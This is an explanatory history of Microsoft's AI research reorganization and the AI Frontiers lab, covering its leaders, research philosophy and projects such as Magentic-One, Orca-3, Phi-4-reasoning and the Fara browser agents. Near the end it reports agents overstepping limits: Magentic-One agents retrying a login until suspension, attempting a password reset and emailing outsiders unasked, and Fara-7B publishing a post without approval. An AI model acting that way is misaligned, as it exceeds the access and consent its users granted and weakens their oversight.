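# The reorganization of Microsoft's AI research after 2020 and the AI Frontiers lab

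## How Microsoft regrouped its AI research between 2019 and 2023

Microsoft Research (MSR), founded in 1991, is Microsoft's research organization and has labs in several countries. In October 2023 some of its researchers formed AI Frontiers, a lab of about 50 people led by the computer scientist Ece Kamar. They worked on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and on agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by taking actions such as browsing or running code. Three years later Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models. Microsoft AI was created in 2024 and is separate from Microsoft Research AI (MSR AI), an older and much smaller unit inside MSR.

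For several years before AI Frontiers, Microsoft kept changing who ran its AI research and how closely that research was tied to its products. The changes began in November 2019 with the news that Harry Shum, the executive in charge of both, was leaving.

### What Shum ran

Microsoft once kept its researchers "cordoned off" from the people whose work shipped to customers, according to CNBC's *Microsoft's A.I. and research chief Harry Shum is leaving* (2019). Microsoft Research (MSR) had its own head, senior vice president Rick Rashid, and Peter Lee reported to him when he arrived in 2010 to manage the lab in Redmond, Washington (Microsoft, 2010). Over time the company drew researchers further into product work, and on 29 September 2016 Satya Nadella, chief executive since 2014, put research and AI products under one executive, Harry Shum. The new AI and Research Group had more than 5,000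 people. It included MSR, the engineers behind the Bing search engine and the Cortana voice assistant, and teams for information platforms, ambient computing and robotics (Microsoft, 2016). In an email to staff, reprinted in MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella's email to Microsoft employees* (2016), Nadella wrote that research and all the AI product efforts were now together "for the first time". Shum had joined MSR in 1996, helped to start its Beijing lab, run product development for Bing from 2007 to 2013 and then returned to lead MSR.

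The group grew to about 8,000 people within a year, by GeekWire's count. In July 2017 Shum announced MSR AI, a far smaller unit inside Microsoft's research arm, with about 100 researchers and a base in Redmond (Darrow, 2017, *Microsoft Debuts AI Unit to Take on Tricky Questions*). It was meant to reunite machine learning, perception and language processing, which had drifted into separate fields. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates New AI Lab to Take on Google's DeepMind* (2017), Eric Horvitz, then director of MSR's labs, spoke of "centrifugal force" and said that computer vision experts rarely talked to language experts. He wanted them to work toward a single system that could handle a wide range of tasks. On the Microsoft blog, Shum described a similar goal of building systems that understand language and act on what they understand. That is close to what "agent" means now, though in 2016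 Microsoft had used the word for assistants like Cortana.

Microsoft therefore meant MSR AI to connect research fields and the larger group to connect research with products. By the time Shum left, it had already broken up part of that larger group, which it had formed in 2016. In March 2018, Nadella created a cloud and AI division under Scott Guthrie and gave it several AI product teams (Nadella, 2018, *Satya Nadella email to employees*). One was Azure Machine Learning, which Shum had counted as part of his own group the summer before. The leaders of the AI teams under Guthrie would still take "guidance" from Shum on AI. Nadella presented the move as a success, saying the group had made strong progress on its main goal of getting research into products faster.

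### From Shum to Scott, Horvitz and Lee

Microsoft announced Shum's departure on 13 November 2019 (Northwest Asian Weekly, 2019). Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and a former LinkedIn executive, immediately took over Shum's duties and kept his own. Scott reported directly to Nadella, according to Neowin. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's head of AI and research to leave the company* and GeekWire both gave 1 February 2020 as Shum's planned last day. His profile on the Microsoft Research site lists him in the post until 1 March, but press reports from the second week of March put his exit in February, which fits the announced date better.

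Scott made his own changes to research in March 2020. Microsoft named Horvitz its first chief scientific officer and put Lee in charge of "all of Microsoft Research". Business Insider India's *Microsoft adds a chief scientific officer to its upper leadership* (2020) attributed both changes to Scott. Horvitz gave up running the labs for a broad advisory role. *Former Microsoft Research Director Becomes Its First Chief Scientific Officer* (Bekker, 2020) listed AI, biology, physics, sustainability, economics and the behavioral sciences among its subjects. Lee replaced him at the labs and continued to run Microsoft Healthcare. GeekWire reported at the time that Lee also took charge of teams that tried to turn research into new businesses.

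Leadership of MSR was divided before Lee took charge of all of it. A podcast page that Microsoft Research (2020) published on 6 March, days before the change, describes Horvitz as director of the labs in Redmond, New York, Montreal, Bengaluru, and the two Cambridges, in Massachusetts and England. The list, which may be incomplete, omits the Beijing lab. Lee already led several research teams in health care and the life sciences, according to MSPoweruser's *Peter Lee becomes the head of Microsoft Research*. By September, his biography at Concordia (2020), a conference organizer, described him as leading research at all eight MSR locations.

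Before November 2019, Shum ran one of Nadella's engineering divisions, which included MSR, and Horvitz directed most or all of MSR's labs. Afterwards, Scott held Shum's place under Nadella. Lee very likely answered to Scott, but this is an inference, because the reports of March 2020 do not name Lee's superior. But according to those reports, Scott had inherited Shum's group and had brought about the appointments. By May 2021 his title had become executive vice president, Technology & Research, as Microsoft's *Kevin Scott* (2021) shows.

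Microsoft's quoted explanation covers Horvitz's role but not the decision to unify research under Lee, the head of a health care business. A spokesperson said Horvitz would give "cross-company leadership" on science and its effects on society and advise on where to invest, in a statement that Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft taps first chief scientist* took from CNBC. The same article reports that Microsoft was working to integrate its health care and other research groups, with Lee to bring health projects closer to the labs, but it cites no company statement for this. Bekker suggested only that Lee's double role "may hint" at more collaboration. CNBC interpreted the change as a sign of interest in longer-term research, according to a summary on Microsoft Research's site. A simpler explanation fits the facts at least as well. Lee already had the health teams, so giving him the labs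 joined the two, whether or not anyone had a medical reason for doing so.

A later GeekWire report seems to contradict this chronology. In 2026, when Lee left MSR for a new post, it wrote that he had taken charge in September 2022. He cannot have started then, because GeekWire itself had reported his appointment in March 2020, and the Concordia biography has him running the labs six months later. Microsoft's *Q&A* with Lee, from a little over a year into the pandemic, also introduces him as head of Microsoft Research and Incubations. His title probably changed in 2022. At MSR's thirtieth anniversary in 2021, *Microsoft Research* still described him as a corporate vice president, whereas GeekWire in 2026 called him the organization's outgoing president. A promotion in September 2022 would explain the date, but this is a guess, as no announcement of one has turned up.

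### Two ideas of a corporate lab

Shum argued for mixing research with products, particularly in AI. "End-to-end innovation in AI will not come from isolated research labs alone," he said in a statement that Callaham quoted in 2016 in *Microsoft forms new AI and Research Group*. He said it would come from combining advances in algorithms and systems with "at-scale production workloads". On this view, a researcher in a separate lab has no access to the load of a service in daily use, and the product team needs new algorithms sooner than the old hand-over would bring them. Shum described his job as making MSR "even more of a value-creation engine" for the company.

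The main public evidence of how well the reorganization worked is Nadella's own account. In the 2018 email he pointed to AI tools for customer service, marketing and sales that had grown out of research and were moving into the business applications group. He also wrote that he was struck, at an internal technology fair, by how quickly new work was reaching products. But he was praising his own reorganization, and he gave no count of transfers from research to products and no comparison with the years before 2016.

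The older idea, a research organization with its own head and some distance from product schedules, had no advocate as quotable as Shum in these years. Some of the better evidence for it is in the announcement of Shum's group, where Microsoft stated that MSR had shared its basic research openly for 25 years and had contributed to nearly every product the company made. That claim is also publicity, but if it is roughly right, research ideas were reaching products long before the company merged the reporting lines. The distance also benefited researchers. Kamar told Halmi, in *Role Models in AI*, that she had "complete freedom" to choose what to work on in her group at Microsoft.

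Kamar was a senior researcher when she said this, the rank she held in January 2018, so she was probably in Shum's integrated group at the time. If so, the merger at the top had not affected her choice of problems. That makes the dispute harder to settle from organization charts, because it depends on whether a product executive can redirect a researcher's work or computing budget, and charts seldom show that.

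After March 2020, MSR had one head again, but he also ran a health care business and a set of incubation teams, and he very likely reported to the chief technology officer. The Redmond lab's leadership also combined research and product work. Its director in February 2020 was Donald Kossmann, a database researcher (Microsoft Research, 2020). Johannes Gehrke succeeded him that year and stayed until 2023. Gehrke had spent the previous seven years in Microsoft's product groups, according to his Microsoft Research profile. While he ran the lab, he was also chief technology officer and head of machine learning for the system behind the Teams meeting software, according to a speaker page at MIT Technology Review. The formal structure of Nadella and Shum's integration had shrunk by then, but individual managers still worked in both research and product groups over their careers.

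### What became of MSR AI

Microsoft announced the start of MSR AI, an umbrella organization, at an event in London, but no public document records when or why it ended. A few years later, its 2017 researchers were listed under the names of labs and groups instead.

Even MSR AI's membership is hard to reconstruct. WebsEdge's *Microsoft Research AI*, an undated page, presents a Machine Learning and Optimization group under that heading, and at least one researcher placed a Perception and Interaction group there too. Kamar's group, Adaptive Systems and Interaction, studied how AI systems could cope with the open world, work alongside people and explain their reasoning, according to Microsoft Research's *Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group*. That work fits MSR AI's program, and the group was in the same city, but its page belongs to the Redmond lab and doesn't mention MSR AI. The group may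 have been part of both, if MSR AI was organized across existing Redmond teams. Shum's description of the unit as "a research and incubation hub" is consistent with that.

Kamar's own path is better documented. She took her doctorate at Harvard in 2010, and in January 2018 she was a senior researcher in Adaptive Systems and Interaction. She later became a deputy director of the lab, overseeing research on human-centered AI, and a technical adviser to Aether, the company's committee on AI ethics, as Microsoft described her in a page without a date. Her profile at Microsoft Research helps to place the promotion. It lists a podcast episode that calls her deputy lab director at Redmond and has her looking back on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, so she held the post in 2023, after GPT-4 came out that March. (The podcast series was already called AI Frontiers, some months before the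 lab took the name.)

Her old group, Adaptive Systems and Interaction, appears in an older Microsoft Research list of Redmond groups but not in a newer copy, which is recent enough to advertise internships for 2027. The newer copy still includes the groups that were listed on either side of it, a team for accessible technology and one called Augmented Learning and Reasoning.

The documents show that MSR AI existed in 2017, that Kamar rose from a research group to deputy director of the Redmond lab, and that the lab later stopped listing her group. It is reasonable to infer that MSR AI dissolved into the Redmond lab sometime between Shum's departure and 2023, since MSR under Lee presented its labs by location and Kamar's management title was at Redmond. But the Redmond lab had listed her group all along, perhaps even while MSR AI was active, so the listing cannot date the change. The documents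 also do not show that Scott or Lee decided to close MSR AI, which may just have fallen out of use.

Microsoft Research was still usually divided by location when Kamar got her next job. A later staff list has Susan Dumais as managing director for New England, New York City and Montreal, and Kamar as vice president and lab director of AI Frontiers, a title that doesn't include a location.

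## Why AI Frontiers was founded and what it set out to do

John Langford, a machine learning researcher in Microsoft Research's New York lab, helped found AI Frontiers because he thought researchers could no longer compete alone. He gave his reasons in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), a blog post he wrote after leaving Microsoft.

Langford argued that by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, other research groups were putting so much support and focus behind their ideas that someone working alone could not keep up. Even a clever idea was likely to arrive late, and to be unconvincing, because one person could not assemble good enough baselines, the existing methods against which researchers test a new one. To show that a new way of training language models is better, for example, a researcher has to train a second model in the standard way, with the same data and computing power and just as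 much care over the settings. She then has to repeat the comparison at larger sizes, since some gains in small models vanish in big ones. One person with a few processors can't do that quickly enough for it to be useful. Langford concluded that research had to be "more organized" than was usual at MSR, and several colleagues agreed.

He wrote this three years later, just after losing the lab, so he had some motive to remember it as necessary. But its other leaders reached the same conclusion publicly soon after it opened. At a Microsoft event in January 2024, published as Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), Kamar said the lab had to coordinate on a well-defined mission and pursue it quickly. She talked less about rivals than about Microsoft, which was releasing new AI to millions of people at a pace that surprised her after 13 years there. Working with product groups showed her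 researchers where the technology fell short. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the new lab with her and Ahmed Awadallah, said it was "meaningless" to plan ten years ahead because nobody knew where AI would be by then.

### The case for leaving researchers alone

MSR was founded on the opposite principle. Its founders, Nathan Myhrvold and Rick Rashid, modeled it on university computer science departments and let researchers choose their own work, according to Microsoft's history of the organization. Rashid recalled in Microsoft Research's *Rashid on the Value of Research* that he wrote a mission statement putting extending the state of the art ahead of contributing to products. He explained in an interview with Microsoft that the company would find a way to make great research relevant, and that if the research wasn't great, the organization had no reason to exist. He relied on peer review to judge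 the quality of the research. Langford himself had listed MSR's "strong tradition of support for basic research" among his reasons for joining the New York lab, Microsoft Research reported.

Jennifer Chayes, who ran Microsoft's new lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, defended that tradition in Xconomy's *"The Best Place in the World" for Interdisciplinary Research* (2008). She argued that demanding impact on a short time scale encourages second-rate work. She had just recruited danah boyd, an ethnographer who studied teenagers on MySpace, and thought a university would have pushed boyd toward more conventional topics until she had tenure. Chayes expected the company to see the lab as a smart investment after ten years, though perhaps not after two.

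Peter Lee was on the same side in 2013, during an earlier spell as head of MSR. He told Scientific American's *How Microsoft's 1 Percenters Balance Basic Research with Short-Term Success* that product development was important but was not why MSR existed. In Xconomy's *The Future of Microsoft Research* (2013) he warned specifically about researchers who were too "mission-focused". If they studied how people could be present at a distance, they would come back with better business meetings and lower travel costs. He wanted them to ask whether musicians could play together from far apart, because he thought playful questions were more likely to lead somewhere surprising. (Ten years later, he was running MSR when it set up a lab that described itself as mission-focused.)

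Lee could also point to a success in speech recognition. In 2009 MSR began working with Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto to apply deep neural networks to it, a technique that had disappointed people since the 1980s. Speech systems had been getting one word in four or five wrong. By 2013 they got one in seven or eight wrong, and Microsoft was using the method in Xbox, Bing and Windows Phone. Lee said that Google and the speech company Nuance had switched to it too.

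Langford drew on the same history in "Headroom for AI development", an earlier post on his blog, written with help from Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb. He complained that speech researchers had spent decades on one statistical method, the hidden Markov model, before deep learning displaced it. He thought the same could happen to the transformer, the design behind current language models. One reason was his rough calculation that a child takes in about one token (a word or part of a word) per second, or a billion tokens in 31 years. Outsiders guessed that GPT-4 was trained on about 10,000 times as many, so he concluded that a much more efficient way to learn language must exist.

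Langford wanted room for unfashionable ideas as much as Chayes and Lee did, but he disagreed with them about what it takes to prove one. If a fair test of a new idea now needs a team and many processors, a researcher who is free to choose any question may still be unable to answer it. This argument seems right for work on foundation models, but much less so for ethnography or theory. It also leaves Chayes's worry unresolved, because a team with a shared goal and schedule can drop a slow idea more easily than a person working alone.

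Kamar's answer was to keep the lab inside MSR. On the 2024 panel, she said that MSR's "traditional" labs were studying problems at different time horizons and taking riskier bets, including some her lab could not take. AI Frontiers could move fast partly because the other labs were free to work more slowly. MSR still presents itself as such a mixture. In *We advance science and technology to benefit humanity*, it promises researchers autonomy and lists mission-focused efforts in scientific discovery and health beside its labs.

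### How the lab worked

Kamar's biography at Microsoft Research describes AI Frontiers as "non-geographical", meaning that its members worked toward a shared goal from different locations. Much of their work was on agents, while several people in New York, including Langford, looked for new training methods and model designs.

Priorities came from what Langford called "the messy middle", rather than from the top or the bottom. He admitted that disagreements were sometimes hard to resolve, and he didn't explain who had the last word. On the panel, Kamar described her researchers' work as a pyramid, with base models at the bottom, models specialized for particular skills above them, and above those the software that coordinates several agents on one task. She said the researchers' purpose was not to explore independent directions and make progress on each. Every layer was to learn from use,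 since even the best systems of the time stayed the same however many millions of people used them. New evaluation methods would act as "headlights", showing how far the work had come. She also wanted the lab to keep asking whether it was working on the right problems, and to end directions that no longer mattered.

The lab kept its code in a single repository, shared by default with all of MSR, which included a tested code base for training small models from scratch. Langford said that building such a pipeline takes a lot of work and that he knew of at least four attempts, including the lab's. The other three were in repositories closed to the rest of MSR. This is the most concrete support for his argument for founding the lab, since it shows several groups in one company doing the same groundwork.

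However, sharing code could not solve the lab's shortage of computing power, which Langford called "an often-severe bottleneck" without giving figures. By his own reasoning, this was a serious handicap, because strong baselines need both people and computing power, and reorganizing 50 researchers solves only the shortage of people. He still thought the lab was doing pioneering work for its size, and more than its members had managed before.

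### Measuring success and reaching products

In an April 2024 episode of Microsoft Research's *Ideas* podcast, Rafah Hosn, the lab's group product manager, explained how she would judge the lab. She put culture first, meaning enthusiasm with enough skepticism to ask hard questions. She would then look at whether the lab advanced the science and produced insights that helped Microsoft and other researchers get value from it. She set no target for any of these criteria. Rashid and Chayes would have accepted most of them, but Hosn put more weight on use, saying that a discovery nobody can get value from "remains an awesome paper".

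Hosn described a bigger break with the past in how research reaches products. A team used to be able to pilot an invention for three months and then take a year to turn it into a product. A researcher passed the work to a research engineer, who passed it to a program manager (the person who plans a product around its users), and then the product's engineers took over. By 2024, Hosn said, four others would have overtaken an invention before its pilot ended. Her slogan was "everyone is a PM", meaning that researchers should think like program managers and ask who would use an invention while they were still working on it. Product teams were adapting too, by giving unfinished work to a small group of users and improving it quickly.

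Hosn looked for product teams that could wait a few months for an answer and whose own scientists were asking similar questions. She did not want to work with teams that needed something to ship the next day, because that was "not frontiers". She thought researchers also benefited from working with product teams, because real use raised scientific questions as well as engineering work. Awadallah agreed on the 2024 panel that the gap between research and products had shrunk. When he joined MSR, he said, people classified research as two, three or five years from a product, but now some findings had an effect within weeks or months. He added that turning a result into a product still took a lot of work.

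Hosn said researchers used to think six years ahead but now thought three months ahead, because by then a hundred others would have published on the same question. Such competition is a good reason to hurry, but an equally good reason to pick a question the others are not asking, as Chayes would have advised. Hosn did leave room for such questions. Later in the episode, according to Microsoft Research's transcript, she said the lab would make bets that were hard to make elsewhere in the company, and that failure was acceptable if people changed course fast. She had not yet worked on an "outrageous" idea herself, but was confident that she would.

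### What the mission statements promised

On the January 2024 panel, Kamar said the lab's mission was "expanding the frontiers of AI capabilities". Her Microsoft Research biography describes the mission more fully, as pushing the frontier of "capabilities, efficiency and control". The biography is undated but features the panel, so it can't be older than that.

When a frontier covers several qualities at once, economists call it a Pareto frontier, meaning the set of options that nobody can improve on in one respect without giving something up in another. Suppose model A completes 80% of a set of tasks at a cost of $10 per thousand tasks, model B completes 60% for $1, and model C completes 55% for $4. A and B are on the frontier because A is more capable and B is cheaper, so going from B to A is a trade. C is not on the frontier because B is both more capable and cheaper. A new model that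 completes 70% for $1 expands the frontier because it can replace B at no loss. But if control also counts, and B fails to follow its instructions 5 times per thousand tasks while the new model does so 12 times, replacing B involves a loss, and someone has to decide whether the extra completed tasks are worth the extra lapses. By the standard in Kamar's biography, then, a more capable model that is harder to control is not a pure gain.

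The abstract for Kamar's 2024 talk at a computer vision conference, *Phase Transition in AI*, likewise promises "controllable" systems. Control and safety overlap but are not the same, since a model that does exactly what it is told can still help someone do harm. Neither the biography nor Kamar's statement on the panel names safety as part of the mission, but Hosn said in her podcast episode that rigorous evaluation and safe, responsible work are part of every layer of the lab's research.

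The larger change had come by July 2026, when the mission, according to a page record from Microsoft Research, was to look at the world through an "agent-native lens", imagining how people and agents could work together without the limits of existing software and procedures. The research areas were now adaptive agents, which keep learning over long tasks; agentic robustness, or consistent and trustworthy performance in real conditions; and agentic ecosystems, in which agents work alongside people. Neither safety nor control appears in this mission, and evaluation, which Kamar had called a research direction in 2024, was not a named area. Robustness overlaps with these topics, but an agent can perform consistently on a task it should have refused.

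The 2026 wording is weak evidence that the lab's priorities had changed. It also omits the "efficiency" in Kamar's biography, though the lab was still publishing on small language models that July. When Microsoft Research announced the lab's move that September, it also credited the lab with "pioneering work in agent red teaming, benchmarking, and safety research". (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The new wording was in place two months before the move, so the lab's new managers probably had nothing to do with it. None of these versions of the mission mentions safety, so the 2026 wording can't show that the lab had come to value it less.

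The lab's handling of releases is better evidence of its aims than its slogans are. Awadallah said on the panel that his team had finished the paper on Orca, a small model that learned from a larger model's worked solutions, and wanted to share the model with other researchers. They never released it because they had no agreed way to check that doing so was safe. They then worked out a review process with the rest of the company, and later models had to pass it. Hosn said that she brought in legal, privacy and responsible-AI staff early so that a team would not finish a project and then have to go back. Both were speaking for their employer, but in Orca's case the lab gave up a release that its team had wanted.

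### A model as one part of a system

In a December 2024 interview with Tech Brew, *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents*, Kamar said her lab saw a foundation model "only as a component of the larger system". A better model improved everything built on it, but an agent also needed memory, a way to learn from its user and an interface through which people could correct it. On her lab's tests, the best systems at the time reliably completed 30% to 35% of tasks, compared with about 85% for a person. She expected advances in models, memory and learning to start closing the gap.

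Kamar herself raised part of an existing argument against this view. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, could do some of the planning that her lab had been dividing among several agents. If each new model takes over another part of the surrounding system, work on those parts is soon obsolete. But she said organizations were building permanent agents for different kinds of expertise, and somebody would still have to coordinate them. She also said she had no data on whether scaling would bring diminishing returns.

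She was firmer in saying that people had to oversee agents until the agents were almost perfect. She called that control "paramount" and not something an agent could override. In an undated interview with Microsoft, she described the right relationship as "informed trust", meaning that a user should know enough about what an agent is doing to believe it is going well, and be able to step in. For example, if an agent plans to find some information, write an email and then query a database, the user can ask to do the database step together, name a different database or stop the whole plan.

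This works well when a plan has three steps. The long-running agents in the lab's 2026 program would make many more decisions between checks. In the same interview, Kamar looked forward to a "society" of agents that deal with one another on behalf of people and organizations. A person could not approve every step such agents take, so oversight would depend on choosing which steps an agent must bring back to its user.

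## What the lab built and what its experiments showed

Langford justified AI Frontiers by arguing that an organized team could run comparisons too large for one person. The lab's papers partly support this argument, because its projects built on one another. For instance, a team of agents from 2024 produced the training data for a small model in 2025. But the later work also cast doubt on the lab's early idea that several cooperating agents would do better than one.

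### From a team of agents to a single agent

The idea behind the teams came from AutoGen, an open-source library the lab released in 2023 for building systems in which several agents share a task. Kamar told Tech Brew that when a problem is too hard for a language model alone, one agent, the orchestrator, divides it into steps, gives each step to the agent with the right skills, and combines the results.

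Magentic-One, from November 2024, is a team of five agents built with AutoGen. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a short slide presentation on the past month's AI safety papers. The Orchestrator first writes a "task ledger", which lists the facts it has, the facts it must look up or work out, and some educated guesses. Then it drafts a plan and assigns the steps. WebSurfer, which operates a browser, finds and downloads the papers. FileSurfer opens them and extracts the main points. Coder writes a Python program that makes the slides, and ComputerTerminal runs the program and returns any error messages so Coder can try again.

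After each step, the Orchestrator updates a second record, the "progress ledger". To do this, it checks whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress, then decides which agent should act next and what instructions to give it. The Orchestrator also counts stalled steps. If the count goes above two, it works out what went wrong, rewrites the plan and restarts all the agents with their working memory cleared. This tolerates small mistakes but keeps the team from following a bad plan for long.

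With two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, Magentic-One answered 38% of the questions in GAIA, a test that requires web searches, files and code. People answered 92%. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, a version using only GPT-4o completed 33%, against 78% for people. No competitor was significantly better on GAIA in October 2024, but two were on WebArena, the best of them at 57%. The estimates Kamar gave that December fit these results. (The two human scores average 85%, her figure for people.)

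The coordination helped. When the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with a simple one that only chose the next speaker, performance on GAIA's practice questions fell by 31%. Fourney and colleagues thought the multi-agent approach was "poised to become the leading paradigm" for agents, though they left a proper comparison with single agents to future research.

In June 2026 the lab went back to a single agent to generate its newest training data. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced a team of agents based on Magentic-One with one agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, rose from 67% to 83%. The researchers wanted the data to come from one agent because they were training one small model to imitate it. They also wanted to benefit from each new OpenAI model without redesigning how the agents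 coordinate.

This comparison doesn't show that one agent is better than a team, because the researchers also changed the underlying model. A lone agent using the older GPT-5 had scored only 58% on the benchmark, less than the team, so the newer model probably accounts for much of the gain. At least for browsing, a better model made the surrounding system unnecessary, a possibility Kamar had raised in 2024 when she discussed o1.

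The 2024 scores are out of date. By mid-2026 the GPT-5.4 agent completed 93% of the tasks in WebVoyager, an older browsing benchmark, and stronger models have come out since. On WebTailBench, the lab's own collection of less common tasks such as job applications and multi-item shopping, it reached the correct final result only 57% of the time.

### Small models with large teachers

Kamar told Tech Brew that an agent that only uses the web needs different abilities from one that helps doctors. She said a small model can be enough if its makers know which abilities they want. Training it still requires examples of those abilities, which the lab generated with larger models.

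In *AgentInstruct*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2024) described a way to produce such examples from ordinary text and code, without a stock of existing questions. In one case they began with a web page about uric acid. One agent rewrote it as an argument that high levels may raise the risk of heart disease. Another agent drew on a list of 43 types of reading question and asked which of five statements would most strengthen the argument. A "suggester" agent then proposed ways to make the question harder, and an "editor" carried them out by adding more tempting wrong answers, such as a drug trial that had found no benefit.

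The researchers did this for 17 skills, from coding to creative writing, and got about 22 million examples. They added 3.8 million older ones and trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, on the whole set to make Orca-3. They also trained a second copy of Mistral-7B on the older examples alone. Orca-3 scored 83% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the second copy, and 57% compared with 43% on questions from exams such as the SAT. Both scored about 28% on graduate-level science questions.

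Langford had this sort of baseline in mind, but it can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity, because Orca-3 had nearly seven times as many examples.

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective method for training Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers looked for questions just beyond what Phi-4 could do. Where they had no verified answer, they treated a stronger model's most common answer as correct and kept questions that weaker models often answered differently. OpenAI's o3-mini then wrote out its reasoning and answers for more than 1.4 million prompts, and the researchers trained Phi-4 to produce similar responses.

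The lab made a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, by adding a short phase of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. This phase used only about 6,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point if it was no longer than 25,600 tokens. Longer correct answers earned less, down to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. A wrong answer lost almost a full point if it was very short but only 0.5 if it ran to 3,702 tokens or more, so the model did better by thinking longer when it was likely to be wrong. The final reward also included a small penalty for repetition.

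The extra phase raised the average score over 50 runs of AIME 2025, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, from 63% to 78%. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, scored 70%. The exam came out after the team had finished its training data, so the model can't have memorized the questions. But the plus version's responses were about 1.5 times as long on average, and it was no better at coding, which the extra phase didn't cover.

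It is harder to say which Phi models belong to the lab. Microsoft Research credits it with the "Phi family of models", but the first Phi model came out in June 2023, before the lab existed. The technical report on Phi-4-reasoning gives its authors' affiliation only as Microsoft, but they include Awadallah, who helped lead the lab, and several people who worked on AgentInstruct or the lab's browser agents, so that model probably came largely from AI Frontiers. Phi-4-Mini very likely came from another team. The bibliography of *Fara-1.5* lists more than 70 authors for it, none of whom is among the 23 who wrote the Phi-4-reasoning report. The evidence for Phi-4 itself is the lab's July 2026 list of its past work, in which Microsoft Research linked the name Phi to that model's announcement.

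Models that reason at length use a lot of memory because they keep intermediate calculations for every token they have written. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught models to divide their reasoning into blocks, write a dense summary of each block, called a memento, and then delete the block's stored calculations. After that, the model works only from the mementos. The researchers found that a memento's stored calculations also retain information from the deleted block that the memento's text leaves out. They released 228,000 reasoning traces with mementos so that others could train models this way.

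Most of this work depended on other companies' models. The lab's researchers started from Mistral's model or, for the browser agents, Alibaba's Qwen models, and used OpenAI's models as teachers. This kept the computing needs modest. Training Orca-3 took about 200 hours on 152 Nvidia A100 processors, and training a browser model with 9 billion parameters took about four days on 32 of the newer B200s. But a model trained only to imitate its teacher seldom outperforms it, and Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher's score as a rough upper limit for this kind of training.

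### Agents that use a browser

The web has plenty of text for training chatbots but no comparable record of people clicking through tasks. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) used agents to create one. For about two thirds of the tasks, an agent explored a randomly chosen website and adjusted its task to what the site allowed. For most of the others, a model wrote a request to suit a particular kind of page. A film's page on a ticket site, for example, might lead to a request for two seats. A team of agents based on Magentic-One attempted each task, and three AI checkers looked for mistakes. This produced about 145,000 successful attempts at roughly $1 each. The checkers agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so some failures probably got into the data.

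The researchers then trained one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to do what the whole team had done. Fara-7B works from screenshots and responds with actions, such as a click at a given point. It completed 73.5% of WebVoyager's tasks at an average cost of 2.5 cents each. An agent based on GPT-5 completed about 91%, but at 32 cents each. An AI judge assigned these scores. When the browser-hosting company Browserbase had people check Fara-7B's work, they accepted only 62%.

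Fara-7B's makers trained it only on public websites, where they did not let the agents log in, buy anything or send messages. For the next version, Awadallah and colleagues built six imitation sites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. They recorded people using the real services, had a coding agent build copies, and corrected the copies over three to five rounds. Because they controlled each site's database, they could compare it before and after a task. If an agent had to move one meeting, for example, only that meeting should have changed.

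Fara1.5-9B succeeded on 72% of new tasks in these imitation sites, compared with 19% for Fara-7B and 79% for the GPT-5.4 agent used to teach Fara1.5-9B. The researchers also copied four real websites to test whether training on the copies improved performance on the originals. It raised a model's success rate on the real sites from 73% to 83%. The comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from other sites, so part of the gain may have come from additional training of any kind.

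Across all three browsing benchmarks, the new models did better than Fara-7B:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench (final result correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 agent (the teacher) | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |

The two generations differ in what they do at a "critical point", a step where an agent should consult the user because it is about to do something hard to undo or needs personal information. The lab trained Fara-7B to stop there, while Fara-1.5 can continue once the user agrees. Fara-1.5 should proceed without pausing if the user has already described the task fully, supplied the personal details the site requires and allowed the irreversible step. If the user just asks for a flight, it should ask for the missing information, fill in the forms and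 get permission before submitting them.

Fara-7B stopped in time in 19 of 23 tasks in a test on copies of real websites. In two of the four failures, it only marked an email as read, and in a third it liked a post, which the user had asked it to do. In the fourth, it published a post without approval. Fara-1.5's makers say it stopped about as often.

Less is known about how well Fara-1.5 works with a person. No user is present during the benchmark runs, so the test software answers each of the model's questions with the same instruction to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point. The researchers report smoother interactions and better user control in internal studies but give no figures.

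### Evaluation and human oversight

Kamar had wanted evaluation to guide the lab's work, and some of its most useful findings were about how unreliable scores can be. Abdin and colleagues tested their models with Eureka, an open-source framework that keeps the full record of each run as well as the final score. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, one DeepSeek model's score ranged from 30% to 70% across 50 runs, and even two averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points. A company that reports one good run can make its model look much better than an equally capable rival. This variation and the gap between human and AI judges on Fara-7B are good reasons to distrust small leads in the scores above.

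Safety scores have a similar problem. Fara-7B refused 82% of the 111 harmful requests in the lab's own test, and every Fara-1.5 model refused all of them. But the researchers had trained the Fara-1.5 models on reworded requests from the same test, so the perfect score is weak evidence that they would refuse other kinds of harmful requests.

During development, Magentic-One's agents took some actions nobody had asked for. They retried a failing login until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. A few times they tried to get help from outsiders, for example by emailing textbook authors. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because human observers stopped them. Fourney and colleagues concluded that agents should have as little access as their task allows, under "maximum oversight".

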